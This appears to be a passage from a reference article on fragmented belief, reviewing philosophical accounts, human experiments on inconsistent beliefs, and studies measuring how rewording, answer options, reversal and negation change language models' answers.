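This reply avoids the problem about octopuses and spiders, because access tables make no assumptions about how the brain works. But we can't use the witness's table to predict how she would describe the man to a friend over the telephone, since it doesn't explain why she treats him as bearded in lineups but not in sketches. The reply also gives up the claim that she believes both descriptions, which many readers would have expected talk of fragments to support.

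Elga and Rayo may not be able to stay as neutral as they would like. In his dissertation, *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, Bendana (2024) argues that even a minimal version of the view, on which people have only selective access to their information, has consequences for what beliefs are. In particular, it undermines the explanatory power of a naive dispositional theory. This seems right about the theory that a believer simply acts as if the belief is true, since that theory fails for Magellan because of selective access.

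### Fragments as real stores

Bendaña and Mandelbaum make the opposite choice. They treat fragments as a hypothesis about how the mind stores information, and contrast it with a strong version of the unified picture, which they call the Web. Each view consists of five theses:

| Matter | The Web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Unity: the mind keeps all beliefs in a single database | Isolation: it keeps them in separate structures and can open each one independently |
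| Conflict | Consistency: when one belief changes, all the others adjust to fit | Inconsistency: a contradiction within a fragment triggers revision, but one between fragments need not |
| Revision | Quineanism (after the philosopher W. V. Quine): revision is sensitive to the whole set of beliefs | Locality: revision normally takes place in one fragment at a time |
| Copies | Uniqueness: there is one copy of each belief | Redundancy: different fragments may contain copies of the same belief |
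| Resistance | Conservatism: the more revisions a change would require, the less likely it is | Multiple resistance: the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change |

The two views make different predictions about which beliefs are hardest to give up. On the Web, these should be beliefs about logic and arithmetic, because so many others depend on them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think people hold on much harder to the belief that they are good or intelligent. Someone who hears that mathematicians have invented an algebra in which 2 + 2 need not equal 4 will probably be curious, but will react much more strongly to hearing that experts in ethics have judged them to be a bad person. Multiple resistance explains this if beliefs about oneself have copies in nearly every fragment.

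To explain when a fragment opens, they propose that each one has a heading, and that the mind searches the headings, not their contents. A new environment usually creates a new fragment. Suppose you learn the word "pusillanimous" on your first visit to a café called Bar Bert. The word goes into the Bar Bert fragment, and you will recall it faster if somebody first reminds you of the café. If a friend later tells you more about Bar Bert while you are in another café, Cafe Cat, that information goes into the Cafe Cat fragment. A mention of Bar Bert will then tend to open the Bar Bert fragment, even if the Cafe Cat fragment contains more facts about the place.

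In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's example of a full search, a person looking at birds wonders when warblers pass through New York. The search starts with the fragment that is already open, which usually depends on where she is. If the answer is not there, the search moves to a fragment headed "warbler" (the headings principle). If there is none, it moves to a fragment headed with something else she has noticed, such as a tree (the secondary property principle), with priority for one that was open recently (the recency principle). The last resort is the largest fragment, the one with the most links between its beliefs (the size principle).

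This answers the charge of emptiness much better. If we know where a person learned something, where she is now and what she was just thinking about, we can predict which fragment will become active before we see what she does. The view also allows a boundary to run through the memory system for animals, since it takes fragments to follow places and topics of interest. Stored beliefs can also leave other kinds of evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that a person who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should judge it true faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which she has to infer.

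The drawback is that the theory could easily be wrong. Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that recalling "pusillanimous" will activate all the other information in the Bar Bert fragment. This is doubtful because, as Norby points out, memories in one system have different cues. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, a chapter that defends fragments, acknowledges the general danger that they will prove either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

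Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account also risks being too flexible. It allows the mind to copy important information into a new fragment, and allows any concept to become a heading if it matters enough to the person. If a theorist chooses the heading after seeing what the person does, the explanation is as circular as the one Norby attacked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum call their principles speculative. They cite many experiments on memory and attitudes, but do not claim to have shown that the Web is false, and suspect that the truth lies between the two views. Their principles concern people who move between places, so applying them to a language model would take much more work.

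### Four tests

The dispute suggests the four tests below, which a fragment account should pass whether the agent is a person or a machine. The tests are this reference's own, and none of the philosophers above proposes them as a set.

If fragments explain conflicting answers, related answers should switch together. Suppose two related answers each change under 20% of rewordings. If they change independently, both will change under about 4% of rewordings, but if they depend on the same fragment, both should change under nearly 20%. A general lean towards "Yes" or "No", like the one Arcuschin and colleagues suspected in language models, would also change many answers at once. A change of fragment should instead turn some answers from "Yes" to "No" and others from "No" to "Yes", so that the answers given together are consistent with one another.

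A change to one belief should affect related beliefs in the same fragment but tend not to spread to other fragments. If a conductor convinces Lewis, on the train, that the railroad runs northeast-southwest, Lewis should conclude at once that Nassau Street does too, since he believes the two are parallel. Back on the street, he should still point straight across it for north, unless the conductor's remark reminded him of what he believes there. Both effects are necessary, because a correction that changes one answer and nothing else shows only that a single item has changed. This prediction comes from Bendaña and Mandelbaum's locality thesis and does not follow from access tables alone. Elga and Rayo's Watson, for instance, adds what he learns about logic to every row.

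Bringing the conflicting information to mind at the same time (co-activation) should reduce the conflict. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose a principle called Merge, under which two conflicting fragments that are open together combine into one, and the mind deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere. Lewis's change of mind about Princeton fits this well. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum concede that the principle is speculative and that fragments might instead open together and then separate again. So it makes sense to ask the questions separately again later, to see whether the conflict has come back.

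Johnston argues that some conflicts between beliefs should persist even when both beliefs are active at once. Someone who has resolved for the fourth time to stop smoking has good evidence from experience that she will smoke again, but she can hardly plan to stop unless she believes that she will succeed. Johnston thinks the smoker should reason with both beliefs when deciding whether to give away her cigarettes. Johnston still finds it useful to divide beliefs into subsystems, but links the subsystems to different methods of reasoning and denies that a person can use only one at a time. If Johnston is right about the smoker, inconsistent beliefs can exist without the separation that fragmentationists use to explain them. A conflict that persists when the agent considers both beliefs together is therefore evidence against a fragment account of that conflict, though not against the conflict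 being real.

Guessing, shifts of interpretation and pretence can all produce conflicting answers, so they should be ruled out. People who are guessing will often change their answer when asked the same question again in the same circumstances, whereas the witness is confident in each of her answers and repeats it in the same circumstances. A shift of interpretation can make consistent claims look contradictory. If "roughly" meant to within 45 degrees, Lewis's three claims about Princeton could all be true, since the street and the railroad could both run northeast-southwest. Johnston adds that a person who says that lichen is a moss and later denies it may have learned something in between, or may have been lying to persuade a friend who is afraid of fungus to come hiking.

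Mere acceptance is the hardest alternative to rule out because, like a fragment, it can be limited to one context. The two should differ in whether the contrary information is available at the time. The man who goes along with talk of a gold tooth could say at any moment that it isn't gold, and would not pay for it as gold. Lewis on the train did not have the contrary information available, and would have bet money on his answer.

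## Do people hold compartmentalized beliefs?

Lewis's story about Princeton is one man's recollection, and Elga and Rayo's witness is invented. Psychologists have looked for the same pattern in experiments, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite many of the results as evidence that people store beliefs in separate fragments. Most of those results have another possible explanation. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo (2025) set three conditions for showing that a person holds inconsistent beliefs at the same time. The person has to give inconsistent answers with no chance to learn anything in between, the answers have to express beliefs rather than guesses, and the person has to acknowledge the inconsistency. Without that acknowledgment, they may simply have understood one of the questions differently. Sommer and Lombrozo knew of no earlier study that had systematically met all three conditions.

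### Responses that depend on the room

Some of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, experimenters ring the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, it salivates at the bell again without any retraining. The same happens with people, and in one rat study a learned response came back after as many as 160 rounds of unlearning. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, the unlearning changed only the fragment that was open in the second room.

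This is good evidence that surroundings affect which learned response appears. It is weaker evidence of conflicting beliefs, because the bell came with food in one room but not in the other, and a single consistent belief could record both facts. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also leave open whether the learner acquires a belief or only an association.

### The warehouse fire

In Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet there, and a later one retracted this, saying the closet had been empty. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, participants answered questions such as what might have caused the toxic fumes.

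According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 90% of the people who had read the retraction still referred to the paint or gas somewhere in their answers. On average, 4.9 of ten inferences fitted the false report. Nearly all of these people remembered the retraction when asked about it. People who read the retraction immediately relied on the false report as much as people who read it near the end.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that participants believed both messages, storing the false report in a fragment about the causes of the fire and the retraction in another, so the kind of question determined which message they used. An access table would need two rows for this, one for questions about causes and one for questions about corrections.

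The 90% figure needs a comparison with people who never believed the false report, because they might also suspect flammable materials. Johnson and Seifert had such a control group and found a large difference, about 1.5 standard deviations. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, found a smaller difference when they repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. Their participants answered six questions by dividing ten points among four explanations, one of which fitted the false report. Those who had read the report and its retraction gave that explanation an average of 21.7 of the 60 points. Those who had read from the start that the closet was empty gave it 15.8, close to the 15 an even split would give. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, and with so few participants the true value could be anywhere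 from 0.1 to 1.3.

Laurent and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the control group read about the paint and gas only in the message denying that they were there. This group mentioned the false cause as often as the other participants did. Some of the answers that mention paint may therefore come from having just read about it rather than from a false belief.

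Even so, carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning about the effect reduced people's reliance on outdated information but did not eliminate it. Whether the false claim explains something seems to matter more. In another experiment, Johnson and Seifert found that discredited information kept its influence when it supplied a cause, but not when the story mentioned the same things incidentally. Offering a different cause also weakens the effect. People may go back to the paint because they have no better explanation. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can accommodate this by saying that people would store a rival cause in the same fragment as the false one, and so revise the false one. But a single remembered claim about paint would be enough to produce all the mistaken inferences,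 so the experiment does not show that beliefs become available in batches.

### Asking the same person twice

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States (30.5%, according to Scientific American's *Are Three Guesses Better Than One?*). They then unexpectedly asked each person for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Second guesses were worse on average than first guesses, but the average of the two was more accurate than either, and averaging helped more after three weeks. Steegen and colleagues confirmed that averaging helps in a pre-registered replication in 2014 (their conclusion is quoted in a McGraw Hill teaching exercise).

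Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that averaging a person's two guesses would not improve accuracy if people used everything they knew each time, because the second guess would then only add error. In their view, the two guesses come from different fragments, whose errors differ and partly cancel out. Gaertig and Simmons (2021) describe a simpler explanation in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, in which people draw both guesses at random from a single range of possible answers. In their example, Sally estimates a percentage whose true value is 55. Her guesses vary but are right on average. If she guesses 45 and then 61, the average is 53, which is closer than either guess.

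Suppose that each guess has the same error variance σ² and that the errors have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of the average is then

σ²(1 + ρ)/2,

which is smaller than σ² whenever ρ is less than 1. Averaging therefore helps unless the two errors are perfectly correlated, whatever the reason for the difference between them. A delay would lower ρ if people forgot their first guess, and they would not need a second fragment for that. Random drawing does not by itself explain why second guesses were worse, but Vul and Pashler had told participants not to repeat themselves, which may have pushed them away from their best estimate. The study also fails the second of Sommer and Lombrozo's conditions, since people who know little about airports are guessing.

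### Knowing better

Repetition makes a statement seem truer, an effect called illusory truth. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that this happens even with statements people know to be false. After reading that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, people rated the claim as more likely to be true, even if they could name the skirt correctly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that, after one earlier reading, participants in a true-or-false test accepted about half of the falsehoods they knew to be false. They do not give the rate for falsehoods that participants had not read before, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to repetition.

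Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat the finding as evidence that people hold inconsistent beliefs in different fragments. The second experiment by Fazio and colleagues makes this doubtful. Their statistical model of the answers indicated that people sometimes judged a statement by how easily they could process it, even when they could access the relevant knowledge. The fragmentation explanation requires that they could not access it at that moment. The result fits better with Norby's observation that people often bring a piece of knowledge to mind and then fail to use it.

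### Dead and alive

Another well-known claim, from *Dead and alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012), is that people who believe in conspiracy theories accept ones that contradict each other. In a study of 137 people, the more strongly participants believed that Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more strongly they believed that she had been murdered.

van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, argue that researchers have misread this correlation. Someone who thinks that Diana died in a car accident will strongly reject both theories, and if a sample contains many such people, the two ratings will rise and fall together. To test this, van Prooijen and colleagues asked 7,641 people in four studies about 28 sets of contradictory theories, and also whether they believed the official account of each event.

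Overall, the correlation between agreement with contradictory theories was 0.40, similar to what earlier studies had found. It was 0.43 among people who believed the official account, but −0.13 among those who rejected it. In the latter group, the correlation was −0.25 for pairs of theories that together require someone to be both dead and alive. In the first study, the 224 people who doubted the official account of Diana's death gave an average rating of 3.68 out of 5 to the theory that the government killed her, and 1.31 to the theory that she faked her death. There were a few exceptions, such as among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, where those who agreed more that it has natural causes also agreed more that it does not exist.

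van Prooijen and colleagues did find some people who accepted contradictory theories, though not many. The preprint *Still Very Much Dead and Alive* reanalyses eight studies with 8,590 participants to test whether people's ratings break the rules of probability. About 40% of the participants most inclined to conspiracy theories endorsed at least one logically incompatible theory. A person who gives a probability of 0.6 to murder and 0.5 to a faked death is incoherent, because the two exclude each other and the total is more than 1. Many people could be incoherent in this way even if those who lean more towards one theory tend to lean less towards the other, so both findings could be correct.

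Fragments are a poor explanation for these answers because participants rated the two theories one after the other, so anyone who endorsed both could easily see the conflict. Sommer and Lombrozo mention other explanations, including that people may answer this way to express distrust of the authorities.

### Whales, mammals and hair

Sommer and Lombrozo's own experiments use ordinary facts that few people have a motive to get wrong. They wrote sets of three linked questions, which they call triplets. In one triplet, the questions are whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Anyone who answers No, Yes and Yes has contradicted themselves.

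In the first study, 500 American adults each answered one of four triplets. Half the conditions used what Sommer and Lombrozo call the opaque order, and half used the transparent order. In the whale triplet, the opaque order starts by asking whether whales have hair, before anything has brought mammals to mind. The transparent order reverses the questions, so people say that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals just before they say whether whales have hair. Participants could answer "I don't know", and Sommer and Lombrozo counted any set containing that answer as consistent.

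Answers were inconsistent for 20.5% of people in the opaque order and 8% in the transparent order. Participants then saw all three questions with their answers and could say whether they wanted to change any. In the opaque order 23% did, compared with 10.7% in the transparent order. Of the 83 people who wanted a change, about 70% chose to change an answer that caused an inconsistency. They seem to have cared about being consistent once they could see the inconsistency.

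The second study, with 274 people, tested whether answers conflicted only because people changed how they interpreted a question. Each participant answered one triplet like those in the first study and one deliberately ambiguous triplet, both in the opaque order. In one ambiguous triplet, participants had to say whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. Someone may say that all ducks lay eggs, meaning every species of duck, and then correctly say that males do not. These answers seem contradictory only because the meaning of "all ducks" has changed.

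Both kinds of triplet produced inconsistent answers, at a rate of 21.9% for the factual ones and 37.7% for the ambiguous ones. Sommer and Lombrozo then asked people whether the fault lay in their answer or in how they had read the question:

| What people with inconsistent answers blamed | Factual triplets | Ambiguous triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answer | 42% | 8% |
| Their interpretation of the question | 56% | 87% |
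| Something else | 2% | 5% |

The large difference suggests that the factual triplets often reveal conflicting beliefs. But more than half of the people who answered these triplets inconsistently blamed their reading of the question. They may have misread it, or they may have said so because it was less embarrassing than admitting a mistake. For a strict estimate, Sommer and Lombrozo counted only people who gave inconsistent answers, wanted to change them, and blamed the answers rather than their reading of the question. These were 8% of the participants, or about 22 people. This is the best evidence among these experiments that people can hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time, and it suggests that a single triplet exposes a clear case in about that share of people.

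Each belief came up under a different question, so participants may never have been thinking both things at once. Sommer and Lombrozo accept that they were mostly measuring dispositions to answer, but they argue that participants had the conflicting dispositions within the same few minutes, with little chance to learn anything that would justify a change.

### Is inconsistency the default?

Philosophers such as Egan take consistency as normal and introduce fragments to explain the exceptions. Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer proposed the opposite view in 2023, and Sommer and Lombrozo support it. On this view, inconsistency needs no special explanation, because no mind could check all its beliefs against each other. Any two answers in the whale triplet are compatible, so finding the inconsistency requires checking all three together. A person with only 1,000 beliefs would have about 166 million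 sets of three to check. People therefore correct an inconsistency only when the beliefs involved happen to be accessible in memory at the same time.

Sommer and Lombrozo also doubt that fragments could explain their results. If fragments follow topics, all the questions about whales and mammals should belong to the same fragment, and people should have noticed the conflict. If each fragment contains only one statement, fragments add nothing to the explanation. Sommer and Lombrozo acknowledge that most fragment theories are too undeveloped to make definite predictions about their triplets.

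Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that some fragments are of intermediate size. The question "Do whales have hair?" might open a fragment headed "whale", which contains the animal's smooth appearance, while the fact about hair sits in a fragment headed "mammal". The transparent order would then work because the mammal fragment had just been open. They could fit the results this way, but only by choosing the headings after seeing them. Elga and Rayo's access tables also fit, and more easily, since they only record what people can use after each question. Sommer and Lombrozo's explanation is very close to Elga and Rayo's.

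Another experiment could distinguish the two explanations. It would ask people whether all mammals nurse their young and whether whales are mammals, and only then whether whales have hair. If people access the mammal fragment as a whole, asking about nursing should help nearly as much as asking about hair did. If each fact depends on its own cues, it should help much less. Sommer and Lombrozo did not make this comparison, so their results support limited access to beliefs but don't show whether people access them in batches.

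### Applying the findings to language models

Sommer and Lombrozo's first condition is easy to meet with a language model, because its weights do not change between questions. Researchers can also ask each question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier questions do not affect the answer. Sommer and Lombrozo had to give the two orders to different people, because someone who has just thought about mammals cannot undo it. The same model can answer a thousand times in each order.

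Repetition also helps with the problem that Vul and Pashler's study raises. A model's answers to one prompt vary by chance, as Sally's guesses do, but a thousand answers to each wording would show whether changing the wording affects the answers more than chance does. Researchers could not check this for a person who gave only two guesses about airports.

The warehouse experiment applies less well to language models. Its participants had to recall the retraction from memory, and they may have made mistakes because the false report came to mind more easily. A model given the whole story in one prompt has both the report and its retraction in context when it answers. A closer parallel would be a model whose training data contained a false claim and, elsewhere, its correction.

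The third condition is the hardest to transfer to language models. When people see that their answers conflict, they generally want to fix them, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum link this to the discomfort that inconsistency causes. Nobody has shown that a language model feels this discomfort. If a model changes its answer after seeing both answers together, it may be responding to the prompt's suggestion that something was wrong, and its statement that the first answer was a mistake is itself an output that needs explaining. A model's revision is therefore much weaker evidence of conflicting beliefs than a person's.

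Any correction a model makes is also temporary. It may conclude in one conversation that whales must have hair and then give its original answer again in the next, whereas a person who realises this may remember it the next day.

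## Which changes in the form of a question change a model's answer?

Researchers have reworded and translated questions, added answer options, swapped names and inserted "not". Some of these changes affect models far more than others. A changed answer does not always mean that the model has conflicting information.

### A score for consistency

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) scored a model's consistency by asking for the same fact in n wordings and calculating the share of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs in which the two answers agreed. For several facts, they divided the total number of agreeing pairs by the total number of pairs.

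Here is an invented model that answers three questions in four wordings each:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? | 1931 | 1931 | 1947 | 1947 | 2 of 6 |
| Who wrote the song? | Hale | Hale | Hale | Hale | 6 of 6 |
| Which river is the town on? | Tarn | Tarn | Tarn | Lot | 3 of 6 |

The model's consistency score is 11/18, or 61%. The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are true, so the second row would count as fully consistent even if Hale did not write the song. Elazar and colleagues tested a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact, and it scored 100% for consistency but was right 23.1% of the time.

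A low score can come from conflict or from ignorance. The score on the bridge question is 2/6, or 33%. One model might get this score because it always answers 1931 to wordings 1 and 2 and 1947 to wordings 3 and 4. Another might have no information about the answer and pick one of three years at random each time. Two random picks from three years agree a third of the time, so its expected score is also 33%.

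Repeating each wording many times distinguishes the conflicted model from the guessing model. The conflicted model gives the same answer every time a wording is repeated, while two of the guessing model's answers to the same wording match only a third of the time. In Elga and Rayo's access table, the conflicted model would have contrary rows, with 1931 in one and 1947 in the other. The guessing model's rows would all spread credence evenly over the same three years.

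Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. In an example from *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, switched between A and B on almost every run when given the same multiple-choice question about being disconnected. The paper presents this as one of the most variable cases in its data.

Many studies avoid such variation by making the model always output its most probable next token, but this can make a model that doesn't know the answer look as if it has conflicting beliefs. If a model assigns 1931 and 1947 about equal probability, a trivial change of wording may change which year it outputs, and it will then repeat that year every time it is given that wording. Researchers need the model's probabilities or many sampled answers to distinguish ignorance from conflict.

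### Paraphrase

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and similar early models, which fill in a missing word, using 328 prompt patterns for 38 types of fact. They compared the models' answers to different wordings of the same prompt, such as "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". The best model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs. This figure was 65.2% for facts that the model got right in at least one wording and 48.1% for facts that it never got right. Ignorance therefore made the model less consistent, but even when it could produce the right answer, it answered about a third of the pairs inconsistently.

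Chat models improved on this. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked models for the birth dates of 128 people in 32 wordings, with changes as small as swapping "exact" and "precise". Their score was the probability that two answers drawn at random from the 32 would match, which is nearly the same as the pairwise score above. GPT-4, queried in July 2023, scored highest, at 70.5%. It gave the right date 54.4% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time when all 32 answers agreed. Across the models, consistency correlated strongly (0.72) with the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page, as one would expect if much of the inconsistency came from a lack of knowledge.

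The most careful recent measurement is by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested 13 models on factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and mathematical problems (GSM8K and MATH-500), always taking the most probable output. A model wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks rejected any that changed the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of 2025, the results were:

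| Benchmark | Right on the original wording | Right by majority vote over all wordings | Grade on the original differs from the majority | Wordings receive different grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, the grade changed on about one question in seven, but accuracy barely moved because the model gained about as many right answers as it lost. Among all 13 models, the share of questions with mixed grades reached 47%. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but neither group was fully consistent.

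The last column of the table needs caution. Answers to factual questions were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that answers one wording and declines another gets mixed grades without contradicting itself, and a model that gives two different wrong answers gets the same grade for both. The share of questions with mixed grades also rises with the number of wordings. A model with an independent 10% chance of departing from its usual grade on each wording would have mixed grades on about 47% of questions with six wordings.

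Faghih and colleagues conclude that a model that gets at least one wording right often has the knowledge and fails to retrieve it. Some of those correct answers must be lucky guesses, since each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess right. They also had models paraphrase the question before answering. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so it was mostly declining to answer less often. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while its wrong answers stayed at about 50%, which supports their view better, though the effect is small.

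Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked each question in a wording close to the source text and in a more natural one, and none of their 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference in overall performance. Individual answers can change even when overall performance does not, so this does not contradict the results for GPT-4.1. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were highly consistent on reworded finance questions, which also suggests less sensitivity to wording. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites work by Moore and colleagues, who found that models were fairly consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones. The remaining inconsistency is greatest where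 models know least, which suggests that it comes more from ignorance than from conflicting beliefs.

### Choosing, producing and judging an answer

Offering answer options makes a much larger difference. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3o, a model that accepts several kinds of media, on the same questions with and without options. On undamaged inputs, they got about 90% right with options and about 66% without. Luck explains part of this gap, since a model that could produce 66% of the answers and guessed blindly among four options for the rest would get about 75%. The rest of the gap resembles Lucille's trouble producing the name Gretl.

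The rules for scoring a multiple-choice test can also change a model's answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares answers to the same questions under different scoring schemes, some of which let a model pass or eliminate options. Larger and closed models answered fairly consistently across schemes, while smaller and open-weight models were less consistent.

A model can also reject an answer that it produced itself. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that in September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked what 7+8 is, but answered False when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. The paper calls agreement between the two kinds of answer "generator-validator consistency".

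A model that approved of everything would agree with all its own answers, so a test of consistency has to rule this out. In some tasks, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues asked the model at random for either a correct or an incorrect answer, and counted it as consistent only if it later judged the answer to be the kind it had been asked for. In other tasks, the model had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. Chance performance was 50% in both cases. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, scoring 95.3% on factual questions, 75.6% on arithmetic and 52.0% on a task about which of two conflicting instructions its text had followed.

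Researchers have since disagreed about whether models are better at judging facts than at producing them. One study found no gap with Qwen-2 on a standard set of factual questions, and another found tasks on which models produced answers better than they judged them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) offers an explanation for some of this disagreement. In its experiments, models taught invented facts were reliably better at judging them than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to each fact. On this account, the Qwen-2 study found no gap because the model had seen those facts more often than that. The paper also reports supporting evidence from leading commercial models.

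*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter test. A prompt asks for a multiple-choice question to be rewritten so that none of its original options is right, and for "None of the above" to be added. A model counts as consistent only if it then picks "None of the above". A failure is hard to interpret, because the rewriting may have left one of the original options correct.

### The reversal curse

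The sharpest effect of question form appears when someone asks for A from B after the model has learned B from A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented people and gave each a description. One of them, Daphne Barrington, was the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences that gave these facts in one order only, with 30 paraphrases of each, and then asked new questions in both orders. The largest version of GPT-3 answered correctly as follows:

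| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For facts that the model had learned name first, the researchers also found that it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name when they supplied the description. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

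The way models learn explains much of this. Each training step only makes a token more probable given the tokens before it. When the training text reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of" followed by a film's title, the step makes the title more probable after the name. The model also has to predict "Daphne" at the start of the sentence, but it does so before the title has appeared, so the step doesn't make the name more probable after the title.

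The probability that B follows A is separate from the probability that A follows B, and the sentence "A is B" trains only the first. Berglund and colleagues suggest, only as a sketch, that the update may add information about B to the network's representation of A without adding anything about A to its representation of B. If they are right, the name becomes a cue for the title but not the reverse.

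The problem nearly disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 the sentence in one order and asked for it in the other. All four sizes of the model scored 100%, except that the smallest scored 96.67% in one direction. Here the model does not have to use the title to retrieve the name from its weights, because both are in the prompt. This shows that the model can infer "B is A" from "A is B". Very small models may be an exception, since *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) examines such errors in GPT-2 when the relevant sentence is in the prompt.

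An access table for the fine-tuned model would look much like Jack's, because his memory of his neighbour is also one-way. But Jack has the information and cannot recall it when given the apartment number, whereas the fine-tuned model may never have formed a link in that direction. Berglund and colleagues note that people also find it harder to recall things backwards, but they know of no human case as extreme as a score of zero.

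Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it did so 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had produced and asked for a child of each parent. GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is less direct than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

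Later work supports the explanation from word order. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) finds that the failure does not come from misunderstanding inverse relations, and that training on both orders almost removes it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing its training data, without adding reversed sentences. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B does not always give a sentence that follows from the original. For example, Daphne Barrington may be a director without being the answer to "Who is a director?"

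Current models show a much milder version. Calderon and colleagues tested facts that a model could complete when it saw the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing words, which shows that the facts are in its weights. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. When it reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

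The disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice options. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but often cannot recall it in one of them. Recognizing the right name among four is easier than producing it, so even a weak association might be enough. On this evidence, current models nevertheless resemble Jack more than the fine-tuned GPT-3 did, because Jack would presumably also recognize Beatrice Ogden's name if he heard it.

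Reversal is good evidence that information is available in some conditions and not in others, but it is not a case of contrary beliefs, because a model that fails to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has not denied that she is Tom Cruise's mother. In the Gemini case of the river and the salt flat, by contrast, both names were in the question and the model gave incompatible answers.

### Negation and linked questions

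Negation can reveal real contradictions, since a claim and its negation cannot both be false. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave models 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, the labels might be that a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label X, they asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. A model's probabilities of answering "yes" to the first two questions should add up to 1.

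Researchers compared Jev, a commercial model that answers with probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. Jev's probabilities for a claim and its negation, which should add up to 1, differed from that total by 0.064 on average. Qwen's differed by 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from the model's first token, and by 0.122 when they asked it to write a probability. In 196 of 480 cases, Qwen's first-token probabilities favoured "no" for both the claim and its negation.

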